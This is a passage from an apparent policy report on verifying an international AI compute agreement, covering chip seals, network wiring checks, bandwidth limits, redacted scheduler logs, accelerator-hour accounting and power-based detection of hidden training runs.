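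After checking a rack, inspectors could put a numbered tag on it and seal its door, so that on the next visit they would need to examine only the seal. The IAEA relies heavily on this method, and Baker estimates that it checks 25,000 seals a year. Seals are less convenient in data centers than in nuclear stores because staff have to open racks for repairs. With 72,000 accelerators and an annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent, staff would break about six seals a week for failed accelerators alone. A practical rule might let them break seals on camera if they logged the reason and kept the old part.

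The cameras need protection too, because software can now generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and storing a cryptographic identity in its hardware, so that inspectors can tell which device produced the footage. They also mention a nuclear system that adds laser scanners to detect movement across a boundary, which means a host would have to deceive both kinds of sensor. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would probably install their own cameras. To protect the host, the two sides could aim them only at rack doors and exits and keep the recordings on site under both sides' seals.

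Inspectors could also remotely check the location of accelerators with built-in keys. A trusted server sends a chip a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than about 100 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is working on its own. The method can show that a listed chip has probably stayed in the region, but it cannot detect unlisted chips. As a cheaper substitute for a visit, Avellar and Grunewald propose ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, though no export regulator does this yet.

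Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of the register and the physical count as "high", and estimate that each would take less than a year to put in place. Joint monitoring of the entrances and exits gets the same rating but might take up to two years. By "high" they mean that they know of no major technological obstacle. They assume worldwide political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. They made their estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

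The rating is plausible for the counting itself, since people already count servers and read serial numbers, but it does not measure how well the scheme would withstand a host with a large stock of replicas. The workload looks manageable. Baker reported in 2023 that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year and that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centers, only some of which held advanced AI chips. Even if inspectors visited 1,000 data centers twice a year, they would make 2,000 visits, fewer than the IAEA's annual total.

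## How could inspectors check how the chips are connected?

Accelerators training a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, called gradients, so the links between them limit how many can usefully join one training run. Scher and Thiergart estimated this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 accelerators, with each group holding a full copy of the model. Every 6.2 seconds, a group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients, or roughly 1,050 gigabits a second in each direction. If the same group answered users' questions, the incoming text would need only about 0.7 megabits a second, 1.5 million times less.

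Inspectors who can see the cables but none of the traffic can learn something about a site's capabilities, though not how the site is being used.

### Inside the rack, across the cluster and out of the building

The fastest links are inside a server or rack. In Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack, each accelerator can send 7,200 gigabits a second to the others. The manufacturer fixes these connections, so inspectors can mostly check them by identifying the rack model.

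Slower links join the racks into a cluster. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave each accelerator in its training cluster a 400-gigabit network card, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The host chooses how to arrange these links, so checking them takes inspectors the most work.

The remaining links leave the site over long-distance fiber. Inspectors can count these fibers where they enter the building, but they would learn little from the count, because every site that serves users needs some outside connection and even one fiber can carry a lot of data. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometer fiber and found that a single wavelength of light, of which a fiber can carry many, could carry 158 billion values a second at 5 bits each. At that rate, sending an update to all 405 billion weights of the Llama model would take under three seconds. Reddy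 derived the 5-bit figure from a tiny model, but even at the usual 16 bits the update would take only about eight seconds.

### What the number of switches shows

A switch is a box that passes data between the cables plugged into its ports. Inspectors can record each switch's model, count its ports, and count the transceivers, which are plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light. They can compare their findings with the network plan in the host's declaration.

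A common design is the fat tree, which Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, adapted for ordinary data center switches. In the three-tier version, every switch has k ports:

- There are k blocks, each with k/2 lower switches and k/2 upper switches.
- Each lower switch uses half its ports for machines and half for the upper switches in its block. A block therefore holds (k/2)² machines, and the whole network holds k³/4.
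- Another (k/2)² core switches join the blocks, each with one cable to every block.

The total number of switches is k² + k²/4, or 5k²/4. With 64-port switches, the network connects at most 65,536 machines using 5,120 switches. It needs 131,072 cables between switches and 65,536 more to the machines. If every accelerator has its own network card, each counts as one machine, and the imaginary site's 70,000 accelerators would slightly exceed the maximum. The host would then need switches with more ports or a second network.

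Suppose a host declares 65,536 accelerators in one full-speed network, but inspectors find far fewer than 5,120 switches. The host may have installed fewer upper switches to save money, which makes the network slower when many machines communicate at once. It may instead have split the accelerators into separate clusters or used a more efficient design. The table compares four ways to connect the same number of accelerators.

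| Design | Switches | Largest group on one network |
|---|---|---|
| One three-tier fat tree of 64-port switches | 5,120 | 65,536 |
| Four networks of DeepSeek's design | 3,072 | 16,384 |
| 32 separate two-tier fat trees of 64-port switches | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| One two-tier fat tree of 512-port switches, at half the speed per port | 384 | 65,536 |

The second and third designs use the same number of switches, yet the second allows groups eight times larger. DeepSeek's design connects the eight network cards in each server to eight parallel networks, and the server passes data between those networks. Inspectors must follow all eight cables from a server to distinguish the two designs.

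The last design is possible because operators can divide a modern switch into different numbers of ports. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) describes a switch that can run as 64 very fast ports or up to 512 slower ones. Inspectors therefore need the switch's model and configuration as well as a count of the sockets on its front.

A low switch count can thus be innocent. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a real cluster that connects 10,000 accelerators with 122 switches, where a three-tier fat tree would have needed 200. The cluster's builders joined two smaller networks instead, and a single job can still run across both.

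A surplus of switches deserves more attention if the host claims to have only small clusters. Suppose the host declares the 32 separate networks in the table, but inspectors find 2,048 extra switches in a storeroom. Together with the 3,072 in use, these would be enough to rebuild the site as one full-speed network. The extra switches could also be spares or belong to a separate storage network. The host could resolve the question by showing purchase records or letting inspectors seal the boxes.

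### Following a sample of cables

No government or agency has published a procedure for checking a cluster's wiring. In a mock inspection, the host could cover its cable labels with numbered tags and give inspectors a wiring plan that identifies the cables only by those numbers. Inspectors would pick cables at random, and staff would unplug one end of each while the inspectors watched which port at the other end lost its connection. If 1 percent of the cables ran somewhere other than the plan showed, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

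Unplugging cables to check connections could interrupt customers' work, so the host might prefer to let inspectors trace them by eye. Tracing by eye is slower and harder where cables run in thick bundles. Either way, inspectors learn part of the network's design, including where the host has accepted bottlenecks to save money. The host would reveal less by showing a sample of routes than by handing over a complete diagram.

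Random checks can easily miss a single cable between two supposedly separate clusters. Inspectors should therefore examine every cable that crosses a declared boundary and use random checks only for the cables inside it.

### A speed limit between small groups

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a treaty could limit networking as well as computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart propose a detailed version of such a limit, which divides accelerators into groups of 128, called pods. Each pod would have normal fast links inside it but only 1 megabit a second in each direction to everything outside it. A pod could still answer text requests but would share gradients with other pods very slowly.

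Ordinary training of the Llama model needs about 1,050 gigabits a second per pod. If a cheating host could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, it would need only about 105 megabits a second. The limit is set roughly 100 times lower, at 1 megabit a second, so that training would take about 100 times as long.

At 1 megabit a second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposal therefore includes a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, loading the model takes about 16 seconds, so the fast period could be very short. A cheating host might use the fast period to exchange gradients, but at 6.2 seconds a step, each pod would have trained alone for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps. Blocking outgoing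 data during the fast period would prevent the exchange.

An inspection of one pod could proceed as follows:

1. Inspectors choose the pod, and the host shows them every cable that leaves it.
2. They check that each cable goes to an approved speed limiter, that its switch is in the slow position and that its seals are intact.
3. Staff disconnect one limiter from the host's network, and inspectors attach their own test device to each end.
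4. Inspectors send a 10-megabyte file of random numbers through it. This should take 80 seconds at 1 megabit a second, but would take less than a thousandth of a second at 400 gigabits.

Using separate test devices matters because a host's server could deliberately send data slowly during the test. It also keeps the inspectors' equipment off the host's network. The host reveals the size of its pods, their outside cables and the position of the switch, but no code, weights or customer data.

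Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and monitor the supply of approved equipment, in case someone altered it to run faster. They also warn about hidden radios, since a wireless link of 500 megabits a second might be enough for training. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A host would probably find this much more troublesome than the limiters, because the cage must leave room for cooling and repairs.

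Images and video are another difficulty because they need much more data than text. Some pods could handle only text, while those that handle images or video could be monitored more closely. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole scheme as highly feasible within two years, though they describe their numbers as illustrative.

### Training over slow links

Researchers have been trying to train models without fast links between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue training from the result.

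*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with this method scored an average of 64.1 percent on benchmark tests, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

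These results seriously weaken the claim that a site without fast outside links cannot join a large run. However, even Google's lowest figure is 840 times the proposed limit of 1 megabit a second, so the experiments show only that a much looser limit would fail. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats chips as one networked cluster if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, and Google's links were slower than that. The treaty partly covers this case by also including chips "networked to perform workloads together", but inspectors cannot tell from the speed of a link whether chips meet that description.

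There is less evidence that these methods work for very large models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had shown them working for models of up to 10 billion weights but had barely studied how the models performed after further training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind Google's announcement, reports that its method did not harm later training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system for models above 100 billion weights, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow.

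Better compression also reduces the safety margin in the proposed limit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a run with 72 billion weights that compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. If a cheating host matched that and exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the Llama model would need about 14 megabits a second, and the limit would make training about 14 times slower instead of 100. Nobody has shown that both savings work together at that size. But there is little room to lower the limit in response, because text inference already needs about 0.7 megabits a second. Scher and Thiergart expect that hosts could compress the text much further, which would allow a lower limit.

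Rahman also argues that clusters too small to require registration could together exceed training limits over ordinary internet connections. Rahman rates bandwidth caps as having low effectiveness against states, mainly because nobody could police every broadband line, and challenge inspections as moderately effective. The difficulty of policing broadband is a strong objection to relying on caps to stop hidden sites, but a weaker one at a declared data center, where inspectors can examine each outside cable.

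An outside link is weak evidence of cheating, because companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to connect their sites. *multicluster training*, a collection of notes on the subject, cites Google saying that it links large groups of chips within and across data centers for training, and a Microsoft executive saying that the company can combine data centers around the world.

A site could also join a run for only part of the day. Google's researchers tested this by adding and removing groups of accelerators during training to simulate spare capacity at night. When they periodically quadrupled the number of groups, training took 62 percent of the original time. Inspectors who visited such a site during the day might see only inference.

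### Inference that needs more than 128 accelerators

The proposed limit also assumes that a pod of 128 accelerators is large enough for efficient inference. That assumption is weaker for newer models. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: many of its layers are divided into parts called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. It has 256 such experts, plus a shared one that processes all text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that inference is fastest when each accelerator holds a single expert, which would require about twice as many accelerators as the pod allows.

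The accelerators must also exchange data at every layer. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that 400-gigabit links would limit a reply to about 67 tokens, or word fragments, a second. Links as fast as those in Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack would raise the theoretical maximum to about 1,200. A host could therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for larger groups or faster links. It could stay within 128 accelerators by putting several experts on each one, but it might then serve its users more slowly.

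Manufacturers also sell much larger groups of chips. Rahman lists a Huawei system with 384 chips and a Google system with 8,960, both larger than the proposed pod size. Allowing them would let a host do more training inside a single pod, where the limit on outside links has no effect. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, the Google system could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a week and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in just under two years.

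The pod proposal suits a high training threshold much better than a low one, and even 128 accelerators may be too many under a strict treaty. At the speeds assumed for the imaginary site, one pod would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart's limit also does little to stop training methods that rely mostly on generated text, because pods could send that text out over their slow links. They acknowledge that the limit might fail if generating text came to take up most of the computing power used in training.

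### Changing the network after the visit

Operators can change much of a network in software, by disabling ports or redirecting traffic, and reverse the changes after inspectors leave. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged their cluster to compare two designs and found almost no difference in training speed on 2,048 accelerators. A host could likewise show inspectors 32 separate clusters and later reconnect them with a few commands, if the cables were already in place.

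Inspectors should rely on physical barriers, such as missing cables and sealed ports, and treat software settings only as part of the declaration. Manufacturers could make the barriers more permanent by building them into chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that communicate quickly only within a fixed group, and others with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the speed of their links. Rahman notes that current chips lack such mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart's external limiters would work with existing chips, but a government that left the treaty could quickly remove them.

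Inspectors could base the interval between visits partly on how long rewiring would take. Turning the 32 separate networks into one full-speed network would take at least 65,536 more cables. If each took five minutes to install, 50 workers would need about 14 eight-hour days, and cameras would probably record the work. But a host willing to train over slower links might need only one extra cable per cluster, which the same workers could install in minutes. Seals and cameras must therefore cover every unused port on a cluster's boundary, unless the host accepts devices that record the traffic, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

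## What can job-scheduler records show once they are redacted?

Inspectors can learn what a site could do by counting its accelerators and following its cables, but they need records to learn what it did last month. Large clusters usually keep such records. A job scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, records who requested each job, which machines it ran on and for how long, so inspectors can account for a cluster's capacity hour by hour. These records also describe the host's research program in detail, so the host has good reason to redact them. No treaty body has published rules for doing so, and the log and redaction rules below are illustrative.

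### What the software writes down

Slurm is a free scheduler that many research clusters use. According to the manual page for *sacct*, the Slurm command that lists past jobs, a job's record can hold the user, the account, the job's name, the machines and other resources it received, its start and end times, and its final state. The state shows whether the job completed, failed, ran out of time or lost a machine to a fault. The record also includes the full command that launched the job and the folder it ran in. Slurm keeps the whole script too if the operator turns on that option.

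Another Slurm command, *sreport*, totals machine time by category, such as allocated, down, down for planned maintenance, and idle. An inspector would want much the same breakdown, but these totals can mislead in two ways. Time counts as allocated if someone has reserved the machines, even if no job is running on them. The totals also cover only machines that the scheduler has records for, so if a host took 1,000 accelerators out of Slurm, the totals would omit them. Inspectors should therefore start from their own physical count.

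Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and moves programs across a cluster. Its audit log records who requested a change, when, and what it affected. The log does not total accelerator-hours (one accelerator in use or available for one hour), so to work them out inspectors would have to match the request that started a program with the one that stopped it. An inference service might run for months between those requests, and neither entry would show what it computed.

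The operator also decides what goes into this log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* states that the system logs no events unless the operator supplies a policy file, which can exclude particular users or types of request. In one mode, the system drops events when they arrive too fast. In the strictest mode, a request fails if the system cannot log its arrival. A facility agreement could require that mode and a fixed policy file.

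### Which fields to keep

Some fields mainly test the declaration and others mainly expose secrets, but several do both.

| Field | Use to inspectors | Secret at risk | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and duration | Accounting for capacity | Size of experiments | Multiply into accelerator-hours |
| Start and end times | Comparison with meters and cameras | Pace of research, likely release dates | Round to the day |
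| List of machines | Finding gaps and double bookings | Cluster layout | Numbered tags |
| User and account | Linking the jobs in one training run | Names of staff and customers | Consistent pseudonyms |
| Job name | Clue to the type of work | Projects and methods | Replace with declared type |
| Final state | Explaining restarts | Reliability of the cluster | Seal; show on request |
| Command, script and folder | Strong evidence of the type of work | Code and settings | Seal; show only in a dispute |

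Removing user names from a job log protects less than it may seem to. Microsoft has published, for researchers, a 2017 job log from its GPU clusters with codes in place of user names. Readers can still see when each job ran, how many GPUs it used and whether it failed, so they can work out how busy the machines were and how often jobs crashed. A rival would learn much more from a leading AI company's log from the past month.

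Here is an invented extract from the log of a cluster at the imaginary site:

| Job | User | Name | Accelerators | Start | End | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48210 | mchen | heron2-pretrain | 2,000 | 3 April, 09:12 | 10 April, 21:12 | Machine failed |
| 48377 | mchen | heron2-pretrain-resume | 2,000 | 10 April, 22:05 | 20 April, 22:05 | Completed |
| 48391 | rortiz | northbank-chat | 400 | 5 April, 06:30 | 25 April, 06:30 | Cancelled |
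| 48402 | tkim | heron2-bio-eval | 64 | 21 April, 08:10 | 21 April, 14:10 | Completed |

After redaction, the inspectors would receive this:

| Project | Declared type | Dates | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Training | 3–10 April | 360,000 |
| P1 | Training | 10–20 April | 480,000 |
| P2 | Inference | 5–25 April | 192,000 |
| Jobs under 1,000 accelerator-hours | Mixed | April | 384 |

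The redaction removes the bank's name and the hint that the company tested its new model on biology. The host rounded the dates but calculated the accelerator-hours from the exact times, so rounding does not distort the total.

Both training jobs carry the code P1 because they are parts of one run that a hardware fault interrupted. At the rate assumed earlier for the imaginary site, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the first job performed about 5.2 × 10²³ operations and the second about 6.9 × 10²³. Each is below the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, but together they exceed it. If the host gave every job a new code, inspectors could not tell that the two jobs were part of the same run.

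The codes must therefore stay the same for as long as a training run might last, and each customer needs the same code at every site. Avellar and Grunewald warn that customers could evade a limit by splitting their work among several cloud companies, and suggest that the companies share information. The host should assign codes at random and keep the key secret. If it derived them from customers' names with a public formula, a rival could apply the formula to a list of likely customers and look for matches.

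If the records of small jobs are replaced with a single total, thousands of minor experiments stay hidden and inspectors lose little useful information, unless the host has split a large run into small jobs. Slurm can already report computing time by job size, so inspectors could check whether the small jobs add up to an unusual amount of time.

Readers can still infer some sensitive information from the redacted records. The first job took between six and eight days, so a reader can calculate that it used between 1,875 and 2,500 accelerators. The reader also knows that a training run ended on 20 April and might guess from this when the company will release a model. Giving only monthly totals for each project would hide more, but inspectors could no longer compare a job with the power the cluster drew on a particular day.

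### A fingerprint the host cannot take back

The host keeps the original log under seal, and inspectors may ask to see samples from it. This works only if the host cannot rewrite the log after learning which entries interest them. A *cryptographic commitment* lets inspectors detect any later change. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

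The escrow for rack lists described earlier uses the same idea, but a log grows every day, so the host must commit to it on a schedule:

1. Each night, the host attaches a secret random number to every field of every new record and computes a fingerprint for each field.
2. It combines these into a single fingerprint for the day and sends that to the inspectors.
3. Months later, the inspectors choose an entry from the redacted log and ask to see one field, such as the number of accelerators.
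4. The host reveals that field, its random number and the fingerprints of the other fields, and the inspectors check them against the day's fingerprint.

The random numbers keep inspectors from checking a guess at a short entry, such as a bank's name. A separate fingerprint for each field lets the host prove a job's size without revealing the job's name.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes similar commitments for the data that enters and leaves a data center. Devices on the outside cables would fingerprint the traffic, and the host would store the data in case inspectors later challenged it. As with racks, inspectors need to check only a random sample. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one, however many records there are.

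The host must keep the originals for as long as inspectors may ask for them. Baker and colleagues suggest that some sensitive data, such as training data and users' prompts, might need to be stored for only days if inspectors find no discrepancies. Scheduler records normally contain neither, so a host could more easily agree to keep them for a year or more. Inspectors would need records going back that far to add up a long training run.

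### Accounting for every accelerator-hour

Suppose the cluster in the invented log has 10,000 of the site's 70,000 accelerators, and the inspectors want to account for a 30-day month, or 720 hours.

| Item | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 × 720) | 7.2 million |
| Declared jobs | −6.5 million |
| Declared maintenance | −0.3 million |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million |

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the unexplained time could have produced

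400,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

That is 0.6 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold common in national rules, but 58 percent of the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit. A second month like this one would put the cluster over the treaty limit.

The difference is larger for the whole site over a year. Its 70,000 accelerators provide about 605 million accelerator-hours in twelve such months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 11.5 percent of them, so inspectors who can account for 90 percent of the hours can rule one out. A run of 10²⁴ would need only 0.11 percent, so ruling one out would require records of nearly all the hours, which even an honest operator is unlikely to keep. Accelerator-hour accounting is therefore a good test for runs above a high threshold, but it is not enough by itself when the threshold is low.

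How the unexplained hours are distributed also matters. They could come from 556 accelerators that worked all month on something the host did not declare, or from gaps between jobs that left each of the 10,000 accelerators free for about 80 minutes a day. Such gaps would be much harder to use for a secret training run. The list of machines, with tags in place of names, would let inspectors tell these cases apart.

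The maintenance figure also needs checking, because it is equivalent to 417 accelerators being out of service all month. At the replacement rate mentioned earlier, 0.45 percent a year, staff would replace only about four accelerators that month. Software updates, network faults and cooling system work could explain the rest, and the host should have repair tickets for them.

### Compute accounting in the six-layer report

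Baker and colleagues call this general approach *compute accounting*. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work took place as described, checking that it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work on known clusters, and ruling out hidden clusters. Accelerator-hour accounting addresses the third task but depends on the first, because a host can fill any gap in the accounts with a false job.

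Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle perform all four tasks, so the layers back each other up. The three that rely on people could start soonest. Compute accounting depends mainly on the sensor layer, because Baker and colleagues would measure a cluster's total activity with outside instruments rather than take it from the host's log.

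The main difficulty is converting hours into operations. An accelerator may run at under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its maximum speed, depending on the work and the software. The calculation above assumed 40 percent. At 90 percent, the same 0.4 million hours would yield 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would exceed the draft treaty's limit.

A host could exploit this uncertainty by declaring a real job but exaggerating how long it took. In one method Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors work out how many operations the declared job required and count only the time an efficient operator would have needed. Suppose inspectors establish that the second training job in the invented log required 3.5 × 10²³ operations. At 40 percent of maximum speed, that takes about 243,000 accelerator-hours. The host declared 480,000, so it must explain the other 237,000.

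The same rule can make an honest host look guilty. If all the declared jobs on the cluster were training and the host's software reached only 30 percent of maximum speed, the inspectors' estimate would account for only three quarters of the host's 6.5 million hours. The remaining 1.6 million hours would be enough for 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on speeds that operators achieve in practice, and even helping the host run its machines more efficiently. Many companies would hesitate to let a rival's engineers tune their software, so a realistic estimate for each type of work is the better solution.

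*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar argument, in which a host keeps a registry of its chips' activities and shows that too few unverified hours remain for a violation. The report calls this argument "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying the work.

### The host writes the log

All of these calculations depend on a file that the host controls. Slurm's administrators can edit some fields after a job ends, and someone with full control of the machines could probably alter the rest. A host could also label a training run as inference or run it on machines that the scheduler does not manage. A commitment cannot detect a record that was false when the host wrote it.

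Inspectors therefore need evidence from outside the scheduler log, such as power meter readings, network taps, or reruns of a sample of the declared work on trusted machines. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists such reruns among its possible methods. A mock inspection could test these checks by planting false records in the log.

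Some cross-checks need little equipment. While walking through a data hall, inspectors could note the time and the tags of a few racks that were plainly busy, then ask for the matching log entries before the host could change them. Inspectors could also choose the size of a harmless job, ask the host to run it, and check that it appeared correctly in that night's records. These tests would reveal a log that bore little relation to what the machines were doing, but would miss a falsehood the host had prepared for one particular job.

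Bills are a useful check when the customer is independent of the host. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use allocation logs to report each customer's total operations twice a year, and compare the underlying hours with the hours they billed. They rate the method as moderately effective and acknowledge that companies could falsify their documents. The method would also miss much of the most important work, because an AI company that trains a model on its own machines may not issue a bill for it.

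Employees can check entries about their own work. An engineer whose project supposedly used 2,000 accelerators in April would know if it had used none. In a procedure that Baker and colleagues outline, the host loads records of how it divided its computing power among projects onto a computer in a supervised room. An employee reads the relevant parts while representatives of both sides watch from where they cannot see the screen. The inspectors take away only a digital fingerprint of the records, which proves that the employee saw the same ones the host declared elsewhere. The check fails if everyone who could recognize a false entry is loyal enough to the host to hide it.

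When inspectors sample the log for such checks, they should choose accelerator-hours at random, not entries, so that large jobs are more likely to be selected. Suppose the host used all 0.4 million unexplained hours for a secret run of 10²⁴ operations. The run would need about 294,000 more hours, which the host could hide by mislabeling 4.5 percent of the hours in declared jobs. Sixty-five random draws would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one mislabeled hour, though they would still have to recognize that the job's label was false. Baker and colleagues anticipate that two smaller violations could be combined in this way, and suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

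### More redaction, more false alarms

Even complete records may give incorrect totals. If administrators mark part of a machine for repair while a job is still using it, Slurm counts that part as both allocated and down until the job ends. On some clusters where jobs share machines, the recorded time can exceed what the hardware could have provided. Slurm also sometimes restarts an interrupted job under its old number, and its standard listing then shows only the latest attempt. If that had happened to the first training job in the invented log, the listing would have omitted 360,000 accelerator-hours, nearly as many as the whole unexplained remainder. Inspectors should specify the exact command and options the host must use to produce the listing.

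Careless redaction adds errors. Suppose the 6.5 million declared accelerator-hours came from 500 jobs that used 400 accelerators each. If the host counted only full clock hours, each job would lose an hour on average, and the total would be 200,000 accelerator-hours too low. Rounding each start and end time to the nearest hour would typically leave an error of only a few thousand, because the gains and losses mostly cancel out.

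Redaction also hides innocent explanations. A six-hour job on 2,000 accelerators might be a test of new switches or the start of a training run. An inspector could probably tell which from the job's name, but has to ask if the name is redacted. If inspectors had to ask about 5 percent of the 500 jobs, the host would have to open 25 records a month, and might reveal more than if it had declared "system test" as a type of work at the start.

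Because many alarms will be false, the response to an unexplained gap should start with the least intrusive step. Baker and colleagues list steps for ambiguous findings that range from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. For scheduler records, the first step could be to open one field of one entry. The two sides should also agree in advance on how large a gap triggers each step, using a few months of the cluster's ordinary records to measure the gaps that occur when nobody is cheating.

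## Which instruments could identify the type of work without exposing it?

Inspectors could check the host's records against measurements taken from outside its software. But the host fears that an instrument will record secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has altered it, the same problem that divided the American and British teams in their warhead exercise.

### An instrument both sides can trust

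The two sides can start by agreeing on a list of instruments that specifies each one's model, settings and memory. For an AI data center, the list might allow a power meter that takes 20 readings a second and forbid anything faster.

Random choice among identical units discourages tampering. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical meters, and the host randomly picks three to take apart and one to install. If the inspectors have rigged all ten, the host can discover this from the three it takes apart. If they have rigged only one, it has a 10 percent chance of being installed and a 30 percent chance of being taken apart. When the host supplies the meters, the inspectors choose.

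Both sides can also inspect the design before anyone builds the device, though this works better for simple devices than for advanced chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only traces of chemicals in its silicon, Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The change left the layout the same and was hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

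An information barrier, like the device with green and red lights in the Torland exercise, displays only the answer to an agreed question. Britain and Norway began jointly developing one in 2007 and describe it in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The device measures gamma rays from plutonium, calculates the ratio of two forms of the metal, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, and shows whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. Inspectors learn whether the plutonium is weapons grade but not its exact composition.

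The partners built the electronics from standard commercial parts and wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check. They tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and later improved its accuracy. They still call it a research tool, partly because they have not settled how to interpret a pass or fail when nobody has told the inspectors what the object contains.

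A version for AI data centers could analyze a power reading inside a sealed box and show a green light if the work matched the declaration. This would be harder than identifying plutonium, because a host can alter the power draw of a training run but not the gamma rays that plutonium emits.

### Five methods, from least to most intrusive

| Method | What it measures | What it can distinguish | What may leak | Maturity |
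|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | Electric current; cooling-water temperature | Training from inference, unless the host hides it well | Daily demand; at high speed, details of the model | Tests on single accelerators; simulations of whole sites |
| Traffic volume | Data per second on each cable | Frequent gradient exchange from text replies | Demand; size of clusters | Uses ordinary network equipment |
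| Network taps | Fingerprints of data crossing a boundary | Nothing alone; they fix records for later checks | Very little, if the taps work as designed | Components exist; pilot in progress |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work reproduces the recorded output | Which model ran and what it did | The whole sample, if the audit computers are insecure | Early prototypes, mainly for inference |
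| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a declared calculation is correct | The same, for small samples | Usually the model's architecture | Demonstrated, but slow |

### Power readings from one accelerator

Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights. Memory speed limits how fast this update runs, so the accelerator briefly draws less power. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

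They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training in three cases. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. The detector caught between 48 and 88 percent of this training, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip in power. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, depending on the model and method.

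*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to identify training from accelerators' built-in sensors. The method records nine signals once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic between the accelerator and its server. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, the software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it caught only 43 percent of the hardest disguised training. The host's software reports the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents forgery.

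A detector that is highly accurate on one set of recordings may be less accurate on another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from an H200. The detector trained to resist deception caught all three runs that hid training alongside inference, but it also labeled every sample of prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The basic version made that mistake 2.4 percent of the time but completely missed one of the runs with hidden training.

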